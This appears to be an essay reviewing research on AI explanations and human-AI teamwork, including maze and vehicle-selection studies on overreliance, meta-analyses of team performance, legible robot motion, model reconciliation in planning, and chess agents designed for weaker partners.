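Tools for explaining particular answers have done less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors a transcript and asked whether a specific change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that translate activations into features, descriptions or answers to questions. None of the tools improved the predictions for any of the three families of predictor. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but they rarely connected the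 two. In cases where that part of the prompt had caused the behaviour, one tool's written descriptions included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. For Gemma's mistake, such a tool might mention both the names "max" and "min" and the wrong range, but the reader would still have to guess that the names caused the mistake.

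## When does visible reasoning help, and when does it mislead?

Reading a machine's reasoning takes time, and if the machine is usually right, most of that time is wasted. Someone who wants to save time overall should check an output only if

(chance of an error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking.

Suppose a coding agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of its tasks, a reader of its reasoning catches half of those mistakes, and each mistake that gets through takes an hour to repair. Checking the reasoning then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes of repairs per task, so a sensible partner would make a 2-minute check but skip a 5-minute one and accept the occasional mistake.

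Visible reasoning can change these quantities, or just the person's impression of them.

| What the display does | Error rate the person expects | Catch rate | Saving the person expects | Time to check | Does the person check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 10% | 50% | 3 min | 5 min | No |
| Makes checking quicker | 10% | 50% | 3 min | 2 min | Yes |
| Makes mistakes easier to spot | 10% | 90% | 5.4 min | 5 min | Yes |
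| Makes checking quicker but also reassures | 2% | 50% | 0.6 min | 2 min | No |

In the last row, the machine is still wrong 10% of the time, so the person skips a check that would have saved time. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If the reader wrongly rejects 5% of the good results and spends 20 minutes redoing each one, this adds 0.9 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 minutes per task, and even the 2-minute check barely saves any time.

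### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people make roughly this trade-off. Across five studies, 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could catch the mistake.

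When no path was drawn, people accepted more wrong suggestions in 25-by-25 mazes than in 10-by-10 mazes. Drawing the path made no clear difference at either size, although the researchers had expected it to help in the 25-by-25 mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, where finding the way out is slow but tracing a line is still fairly quick, seeing the path reduced overreliance, and people chose the right exit more often.

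The format of the explanation also mattered. Some participants got the same path in words ("left, up, right, up") and had to map it onto the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. The written path contained everything needed to catch the mistakes, so the difference probably came from the effort of using it.

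In the most explicit version, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall. The fifteen people who used this version faced about 45 wrong suggestions between them and accepted none, a striking result even for such a small group. But a machine that can detect where its path crosses a wall could presumably have rejected the path before suggesting it, so the result is more relevant to cases where software can flag a suspicious step but can't fix it.

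People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. In the last study, people could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the suggestion, or fewer for solving it with the explanation too. They gave up about 17 more credits for the explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

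These studies are good evidence that overreliance is partly a choice about effort, and that designers can change that choice. They are weaker evidence about how much explanations help in practice, because Vasconcelos and colleagues made every explanation accurate and every mistake visible.

### Verifying the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a stricter test, arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Mazes suit this test well because, like many problems in computer science, they are slow to solve but quick to check. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an extreme case.

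Two examples show that highlighting the text behind a machine's answer can help the reader or fail to. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, a machine answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, which settles the question. When asked whether a film review is positive, a machine says yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. Those words may have driven its answer, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can only discover this by reading the whole review, which is the task the machine was supposed to help with.

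The highlights in the film review could therefore be fully faithful and still mislead. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision, although faithful explanations may, over time, help people learn what a machine can do.

Even a very inaccurate machine can be useful if a person can verify its answers. In another of their examples, a person working alone classifies 80% of images correctly and the machine only 10%. If the person can always tell when the machine is right, they can accept those answers and classify the rest themselves, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

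What a person can verify depends on the question. If someone wants to know whether a maze has a way out, a valid path proves that it does, though a broken path doesn't rule out another route. If they want the nearest of three exits, one valid path isn't enough, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Many of the questions operators ask a machine require this kind of comparison. For example, a search drone's operator can see that the route to the ridge is possible, but wants to know whether it is better than the alternatives.

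To support the argument, Fok and Weld classify 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the team achieved complementary performance, meaning that person and machine together did better than either would alone. All five results with verifiable explanations showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the machine's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce it without explanations.

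This fit may look closer than it is, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were public, and many of the cases are open to judgement. The maze studies also show that verifiability isn't enough to reduce overreliance. People could verify the drawn path in the small mazes too, but overreliance didn't fall there, presumably because they could solve those mazes almost as quickly as check the path.

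### Reasoning that only increases agreement

When people can't easily verify an answer, they may still treat the presence of reasoning as a sign that the answer is right. Many early experiments could not detect this because the machine was more accurate than the participants, so participants scored higher just by agreeing with it more often, as with Display A in the invented example near the start. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. It used three datasets, with tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and solving logic problems.

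Teams did better than either the person or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve the results further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations written by people had the same effect, so the problem was not just poor machine-written text. They suggest that judging sentiment was too easy for an explanation to save much effort, while the explanations of the logic problems took too much effort to follow. This account fits the maze results, but they proposed it after seeing the outcome.

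Larger reviews suggest that teams often fail to combine the strengths of both partners. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23. Teams beat the better partner when that was the person and fell short when it was the AI. This comparison is slightly unfair to teams, because picking the higher of two noisy averages tends to overstate the better partner's performance, but that probably explains only some of the shortfall.

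*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update, covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched the literature, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. Human-AI teams did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments.

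In the update, teams gained more over people alone when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the gain was also larger when the AI was the stronger partner, and people can then improve just by agreeing with it. The paper does not report a similar association between explanations and outperforming both people alone and the AI alone, which would be better evidence that people had become more selective about when to follow the AI. It describes these analyses as exploratory and does not correct for multiple comparisons.

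Accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong can also be a reasonable decision. Fok and Weld describe a person who is right 60% of the time and a machine that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and accepts one of the machine's rare mistakes, they have still made the right choice given what they knew. A display that led them to question this machine more often would probably make the team perform worse.

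### Finding out whether the answer was right

Reading a machine's explanations can also teach people when to doubt it, but only if they later find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions that showed participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

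The table shows how teams compared with the better of the two partners, again in standard deviations, when the AI explained itself.

| | Number of effect sizes | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when feedback lets people learn how reliable the machine is. For example, someone might learn that the machine tends to be wrong when its explanation emphasises a particular feature. They would need both the feedback and the explanation to see this pattern.

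The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The estimate with feedback comes from only 24 effect sizes and could be zero or negative. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so studies with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways. For example, they may tend to use tasks with clear answers, which are also easier to verify. The direction of the effects stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, but verifiability may not be among those factors.

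If the finding holds up, explanations may be less useful to operators who rarely learn how their decisions turned out than to the students in the Australian experiments, who found out after every mission. The explanations might only make those operators more willing to agree with the machine.

### With a recommendation, or without one

*Deciphering automation transparency* tested whether it is better to show people the machine's analysis without its recommendation, so that they have to think for themselves. In the study, 142 students did a version of the Australian vehicle-selection task. One group saw only the basic display, while the others also saw bar graphs of the system's calculations at one of two levels of detail. Everyone completed 60 missions with a recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

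Among students who received a recommendation, those who also saw the graphs chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, about half a standard deviation better than those who didn't. Without a recommendation, students who saw the graphs were right 86% of the time, and the graphs made no detectable difference. The paper concludes that the extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

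That conclusion goes a bit too far. An effect that is significant in one condition and not in the other doesn't show that the conditions differ, and a direct test found no significant difference (p = 0.28). But the results also don't support the idea that removing the recommendation makes the information more useful. Students read the graphs slightly more critically without it, correctly judging 94% of the time whether the information was accurate, compared with 93% with it, but they didn't choose better vehicles.

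A recommendation may help because it gives people a specific claim to check. Without one, it takes more effort to work out an answer from the same graphs. The students took longer to make correct decisions with the graphs than without them, but they were faster with the more detailed graphs than with the simpler ones (15.7 seconds versus 19.9). The detailed version showed how the system had adjusted each score, so students could compare its arithmetic with the map. More information can therefore make checking faster if it saves the reader a calculation.

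### Letting people choose when to look

If checking helps only in some cases, designers could let people decide when to view the reasoning. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, using the vehicle-selection task again in two experiments with 73 and 88 students. Students sometimes got the fuller display automatically, sometimes got the simpler one, and sometimes chose between them on each mission.

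Students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it added no waiting time. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it and 12 opened it every time. In the first experiment, students tended to choose it for missions they had already rated as more difficult. This is roughly what the cost-of-checking model predicts, if people expect the machine to make more mistakes on hard missions.

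But the students did not respond clearly to the stakes. They chose the fuller display on 40% of missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus and on 37% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Higher payments did reduce overreliance in the mazes. The difference in penalties may have been too small to matter to the students, or they may have found difficulty easier to judge than risk.

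Students were no more accurate when they had a choice than with either fixed display, and in the first experiment having a choice increased their workload. To choose well, people need to know when they are likely to miss a mistake, and they may not. If a mission looks easy, they have no reason to open the display, even when the recommendation is wrong.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues also pooled six of their group's experiments that compared the fixed displays. On average, the fuller display made decisions faster and led people to accept more of the right advice but not to reject more of the wrong advice, as in the earlier experiment with the Recommender.

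### Making people commit first

One remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer or its reasoning. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", including making people commit to their own answer first or wait before they get help. These reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone.

This improvement had several drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also accepted less of the machine's correct advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, benefited disproportionately. They already tend to get the most from demanding interfaces, so the remedy may be least helpful to the people who need it most.

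Committing first can also take more time than it saves. In the example of the coding agent, even someone who caught every mistake would save only 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes per task, so it isn't worthwhile if working out their own answer takes 10 minutes. It makes much more sense for a doctor who can form a first impression of a scan in seconds, and for whom a mistake would be very serious. When an agent works on a task for hours, committing to a complete answer first would mean doing the work oneself, but a person could still write down what they expect the result to look like.

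Nor does commitment fully protect people from persuasive reasoning, as Chen, Gao and Liang's experiment with hiring decisions showed.

### Writing traces for their readers

Another approach is to rewrite the reasoning so that it is easier to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a language model divides its solution to a maths problem into self-contained steps, each with a goal, premises and a partial result. Readers can click on a step to see which earlier steps it depends on. If they find a mistake, they can comment on that step, and the model redoes the solution from there. The format did not reduce the accuracy of the large model used in the experiment.

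Eighty people used either this format or an ordinary trace to judge four solutions, two of which were wrong.

| | Structured trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions corrected, among people who spotted a mistake | 36% | 60% |

People found the structured trace significantly easier to use and more useful, but they did no better with it. Both performance measures were lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The last row includes only people who recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, which was 13 of the 37 with the structured trace (35%) and 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one (56%). This gap could just about be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the structured trace helped people find mistakes.

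Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured traces may have offset their benefits, since they were about three times as long as ordinary ones. Each step repeats the context needed to check it, so individual steps may be easier to verify while the whole solution takes longer to check. The experiment did not vary length separately, so this remains a guess. A good next experiment would test shorter traces that keep the links between steps.

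### Fitting the display to the partner's workload

A shorter explanation helps only if it leaves out the right things. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* presents a mathematical way to choose what to leave out. The researchers explained reward functions by grouping similar situations and showing one value for each group. More groups give more detail but take more effort to read.

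The method separates two properties of such a display. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that the grouping preserves about the original situations. Distortion is the average squared error that someone would make if they predicted each reward from its group. In an invented example, four squares on a map have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. Both of the following displays use two groups of two, so both have a complexity of 1 bit:

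- Grouping 1 with 0.8, and −0.8 with −1, gives group averages of 0.9 and −0.9. Every prediction is off by 0.1, so the distortion is 0.01.
- Grouping 1 with −1, and 0.8 with −0.8, gives two averages of 0. The distortion is (1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64)/4 = 0.82, and the display is useless.

For each level of complexity, the information-bottleneck method finds a grouping that preserves as much information about the rewards as possible. Two experiments, with 51 and 47 participants, compared these groupings with deliberately poor ones. Participants ranked features by their importance to the reward, planned a route to collect as much reward as possible, and rated their workload.

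In the first experiment, which used a grid of 25 squares, people understood the rewards much less well when distortion was higher. For the two reward layouts, the correlations with distortion were −0.83 and −0.97 for ranking and −0.68 and −0.63 for planning. More complex displays also felt like more work, although this was clear for only one layout when each was analyzed separately (correlations of 0.53 and 0.23).

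The second experiment used colours instead of locations and had weaker results. Higher distortion still made people worse at ranking, but it had no reliable effect on how well they planned a route. The explanation people were shown was in a separate chart, so they had to translate it before they could use it, much like the written directions in the mazes. Some people also found the best route by guessing.

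A designer could use these relationships to decide how much workload a partner can accept, find the level of complexity that produces it, and then choose the display with the least distortion at that level. A drone operator watching five other aircraft might get a map with two regions, while an operator with nothing else to do might get eight. The procedure is sensible but untested, since the experiments examined only the relationships behind it. Participants had no time limit and no other task, and nobody compared a display sized this way with an ordinary one. The designer also needs to know the machine's true reward function, which is rarely possible for a system that has learned its goals from data.

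## Can a machine act so that its partners need no explanation?

Soldiers who work with dogs manage without any explanation from the dog. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that they should treat opaque AI systems in much the same way, by training with one particular system until they can predict it. He accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design and repair these systems. His argument about the people who deploy them has four premises:

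1. To use a machine responsibly, a person has to know what it will do in a given situation, but not why. Soldiers can learn when an anti-tank munition works and when it fails without being able to repair one.
2. People can learn this through long experience with the machine, as handlers do with their dogs.
3. Explanations are a poor substitute during a mission. If the machine operates without oversight, nobody is there to read them. If someone is overseeing it, a short explanation leaves out subtle factors and a long one takes too much time.
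4. Explanations can make the training seem unnecessary. Commanders may treat them as a "check box" and give the machine to someone who barely knows it.

Wood illustrates the second premise with his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell six kinds of Buddy's sniffing apart, including the kind that means Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to find it before Wood can stop him. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster than usual, but the stranger wouldn't know what is usual for Buddy.

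The first premise has some experimental support. Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line workers could make good decisions once they knew when Marvin failed, although they never learned why. The fourth premise is a prediction about how organisations will behave, and Wood gives no data for it. He discusses the USS Vincennes, a warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. He attributes the disaster to failures of teamwork, including overconfidence in the ship's combat system, and not to the system's opacity. The case shows that explanations don't prevent every disaster, but it doesn't show that they make disasters more likely.

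One objection is that experience is a poor guide to new situations. Wood replies that a good handler also learns to recognise when a dog may become unpredictable. This works less well for software, because an update can make past experience misleading, as it did for Marvin's partners. An explanation may cover cases that nobody has seen yet. People who watched the Minecraft robot with its decision tree on display were better at predicting its behaviour under other conditions. But an explanation can also mislead in new cases, as GPT-5.2's stated principle did in the dilemma about swerving.

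Another objection is that accountability requires reasons. If a machine attacks the wrong target, investigators need to find out what it mistook the target for and who could have prevented the attack. A handler who says "it has always behaved well" has justified deploying the machine, but not that particular attack. Wood can accept much of this, since he wants explanations for troubleshooting after a mission. A faithful record, read later, would meet this need without giving the handler anything to read in combat. But someone who has to approve each attack needs a reason at the time.

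The dog example also gives some support to the other side. Wood predicts Buddy from both past experience and visible signs of what Buddy wants at that moment. A machine may give no such signs unless its designers add them.

### Movements that reveal a goal

Robots can give these signs through the way they move. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that earlier researchers had often treated as one. A movement is predictable if it is what observers expect once they know the robot's goal, and legible if it lets them work out the goal quickly and confidently. The two properties can conflict when several goals are possible.

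Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe the mathematics. They assume that observers expect the robot to be efficient, so that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. By Bayes' rule, and with an approximation that makes the calculation manageable, the probability of goal G is then

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−c − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G)),

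where c is the cost of the path so far, V(Q, G) is the lowest cost of reaching G from the hand's current position Q, and V(S, G) is the lowest cost from the starting point S. The fraction measures how efficient the movement would be if G were the goal.

Suppose a robot wants the right-hand one of two cups. The cups are about 22 cm apart, and each is 40 cm from the robot's hand. Every 2 cm of movement adds one unit of cost, and the robot's partner initially considers both cups equally likely. The cost so far is the same whichever cup the robot wants, so it cancels out, and the partner's inference depends only on how much closer the hand has come to each cup.

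| | Direct path | Path that curves to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved so far | 10 cm | 11 cm |
| Distance left to the right-hand cup | 30 cm | 30 cm |
| Distance left to the left-hand cup | 32 cm | 35 cm |
| Odds in favour of the right-hand cup | e^(5 − 4), or 2.7 to 1 | e^(5 − 2.5), or 12 to 1 |
| Probability of the right-hand cup | 73% | 92% |

The curved path is less predictable than the direct one but more legible. It makes the whole movement only about 1 cm longer, and it lets the partner reach for the other cup sooner.

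Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility by averaging the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. They found that maximising this score can make a robot exaggerate its movement too much. With two goals, an ever wider curve may keep raising the score, but a real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or had a different goal. They therefore limit how inefficient the path may become.

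In the first experiment, 432 people watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reaching for one of two objects. Observers identified the goal sooner and more accurately when the movement was legible, but the effect was small. The supposedly predictable path matched people's expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, each described a different path. This is a serious practical problem because the method depends on knowing what observers expect.

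In the second experiment, larger curves made the dot's goal clearer up to a point and then stopped helping. In a follow-up, people who saw the first half of the most exaggerated movement were less confident about the goal than people who saw a moderate curve, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. These results support the idea of a limit, but the participants only watched slowed-down videos, so the experiments don't show that legible movements make a team work better.

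### Changing the plan or correcting the partner

In longer tasks, a partner may know the machine's goal and still find its plan strange. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) call a plan explicable if it is close to one the partner expects, which is roughly what Dragan and Srinivasa mean by "predictable". Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictable" for behaviour that leaves few ways to complete the plan. A robot halfway through a tunnel with only one exit is predictable in this sense, even if its partner has no idea why it went in.

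A machine that plans explicably may accept a worse plan to avoid surprising its partner. A simple version chooses the plan with the lowest value of

(the machine's own cost) + λ × (distance from the plan the partner expects),

where λ is the weight it gives to meeting expectations.

In an invented example, a rescue robot has to carry a medical kit through a damaged building. Its partner has an old floor plan and doesn't know four facts. Rubble adds 11 minutes to the corridor route, and flooding adds 6 to the hall route. In the yard, debris adds 4 minutes, but a gap in the fence saves 4. A route's distance from the expected plan is the number of extra minutes it would take according to the partner's floor plan.

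| Route | Time the partner expects | Real time | Value the robot minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 min | 15 min | 15 |
| Hall | 6 min | 12 min | 12 + 2λ |
| Yard | 9 min | 9 min | 9 + 5λ |

If λ is below 1, the robot crosses the yard. Between 1 and 1.5, it takes the hall as a compromise, and above 1.5, it clears its way through the corridor, as its partner expects. Meeting this expectation makes the casualty wait 6 minutes longer, and the partner still has the wrong floor plan.

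In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its best plan and corrects its partner's model of the task. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define the problem as finding a set of true corrections that makes the robot's plan the best one in the partner's model too. They look for the smallest such set.

If the robot mentions only the rubble, its partner will expect it to use the hall. If it mentions the rubble and the flooding, the partner's estimates become 15, 12 and 9 minutes, and the yard looks fastest. Mentioning the rubble and the gap in the fence also works, because the yard then seems to take 5 minutes and the hall 6. Both explanations contain two facts, but people may not find them equally useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which users valued theoretically equivalent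 explanations differently. Here, mentioning the flooding could also keep someone from walking into it.

Either explanation can fail if the partner later finds out about the debris. The yard then seems to take 13 minutes after the first explanation, or 9 after the second, and the hall looks faster again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define the smallest explanation that no further correction can overturn. Here it consists of the rubble, the flooding and the gap in the fence, so the robot never has to mention the debris.

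These explanations are short because they contain only what the partner is missing. In Chakraborti and colleagues' tests on standard planning problems, some contained only about a fifth of the differences between the robot's model and the human's. But finding them can be slow. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed in three ways and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The tests involved no people, and the researchers made the "human" models by deleting random parts of the robot's model.

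The method also assumes that the robot knows what its partner believes, and that the partner can plan as well as the robot. The second assumption fails in cases like AlphaGo's move 37. Lee Sedol knew the rules and could see the whole board, so he wasn't missing any facts. Model reconciliation suits partners who lack information or are wrong about the machine's goal, but not partners who can't follow a deep search.

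### Chess engines that make allowances for a weaker partner

When the reason for a move is too complicated to explain, a machine could still choose moves that its partner can follow up. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this in two forms of team chess in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024). In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides whether the stronger or the weaker partner makes it, and they can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the stronger partner names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses the move.

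In the main experiments, the weaker partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, a superhuman engine. Hamade and colleagues built three alternatives to Leela:

- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's own judgement of moves and positions.
- The lookahead agent uses models of the other players to work out which move or piece gives its team the best chance on average.
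- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on games between mixed teams.

The table shows each agent's share of the points against Leela, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column gives the tag-team agents' results in ordinary chess, without partners.

| Maia's partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
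| Lookahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Another copy of Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

All three agents beat Leela in team play, although they were much weaker on their own. A second copy of Maia was a terrible partner, so weakness alone doesn't explain their success. In the tag-team games, each of the lookahead agent's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, about 0.2 more than Leela's 1.16. But each of its partner's moves lowered it by an average of only 3.37 points, about 0.8 less than the 4.21 for Leela's partner.

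Part of this advantage came from tricking the weaker opponent, the other team's Maia. A version of the lookahead agent that only tried to do this scored 62.5%, while one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%. The second figure is more relevant to a rescue team, which has no opponent.

The agents also depended on having a partner similar to the one they were designed for. Lookahead agents built around a generic Maia had a median score of 53.3% when paired with programs that imitated 23 individual players. When the partner was a weakened conventional engine, about as strong as Maia but with a very different style, agents designed for Maia scored 44% and lost to Leela's team. Self-play conventions have a similar problem, although these agents had adapted to a weaker player rather than to copies of themselves.

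All the partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. Maia chooses moves much as people do, but it can't lose confidence in a partner or get used to one. A little evidence from people comes from Hanabi, where Kantack's agent did well with strangers without explaining anything. These results are a good reason to test the approach with people. They also support part of Wood's case for joint training, although here only the machine learned about its partner.

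### Can a machine share its partner's awareness?

Humr and colleagues doubt that even well-designed behaviour can give people and machines a shared awareness of their situation. By shared awareness they mean that the partners take part in the situation with equal comprehension, risks and goals, not just that they exchange information or agree on the facts. They argue that machines lack three things this requires, and that the gap will probably remain unbridgeable "for the near future".

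The first is requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a system needs at least as many possible responses as there are kinds of disturbance it has to cope with. Humr and colleagues argue that a machine with a few sensors and actuators can't match the variety of a battlefield, and that its partner won't know what it can sense. This objection fits a simple drone well, but it is weaker against current language-model agents, which can read text and images, write their own software and complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

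The law also doesn't require each member of a team to cope with everything alone. A person can't see infrared light, and a drone may not know the commander's intentions, but together they can respond to both. Still, a person often doesn't know what a machine has sensed, though a display could help.

The second missing ability is counterfactual reasoning, or thinking about what would have happened if something had been different. Humr and colleagues say that computers are mostly limited to finding patterns in what they observe. They give the example of a drone that always took off from the same spot. It gradually wore hollows in the runway, until its programmed thrust could no longer move it out of them.

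Current systems can reason counterfactually, so the general claim that machines cannot is out of date. The lookahead chess agent compares what would happen if different players made the next moves, and the rescue robot in the invented example could calculate how long the corridor would have taken. Language models can also get better at predicting how a different prompt would change their answers, although Karvonen and colleagues had to train them to do it. But these systems are not yet reliable enough for a partner to take their answers on trust, and models' explanations still sometimes lead people to expect the wrong behaviour.

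Finally, Humr and colleagues argue that a machine has no "algedonic" feedback, a signal like pain or pleasure that steers a system towards its goals. A soldier under fire feels distress until the threat is gone, while a machine risks nothing and can't suffer punishment for its choices. If the signal only has to steer behaviour, many current systems have something similar, because reinforcement learning rewards them for success during training. But most of them stop learning from such a signal once they are in use, so they are only loosely comparable to a soldier under fire.

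If the signal has to involve feeling, the premise is much harder to test, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels anything. It is also unclear why a team would need its machine to feel. A combat dog can feel pain and shares its handler's danger, but it doesn't understand the purpose of the mission. A drone pilot on another continent may understand the situation of the soldiers below very well without sharing any of their danger.
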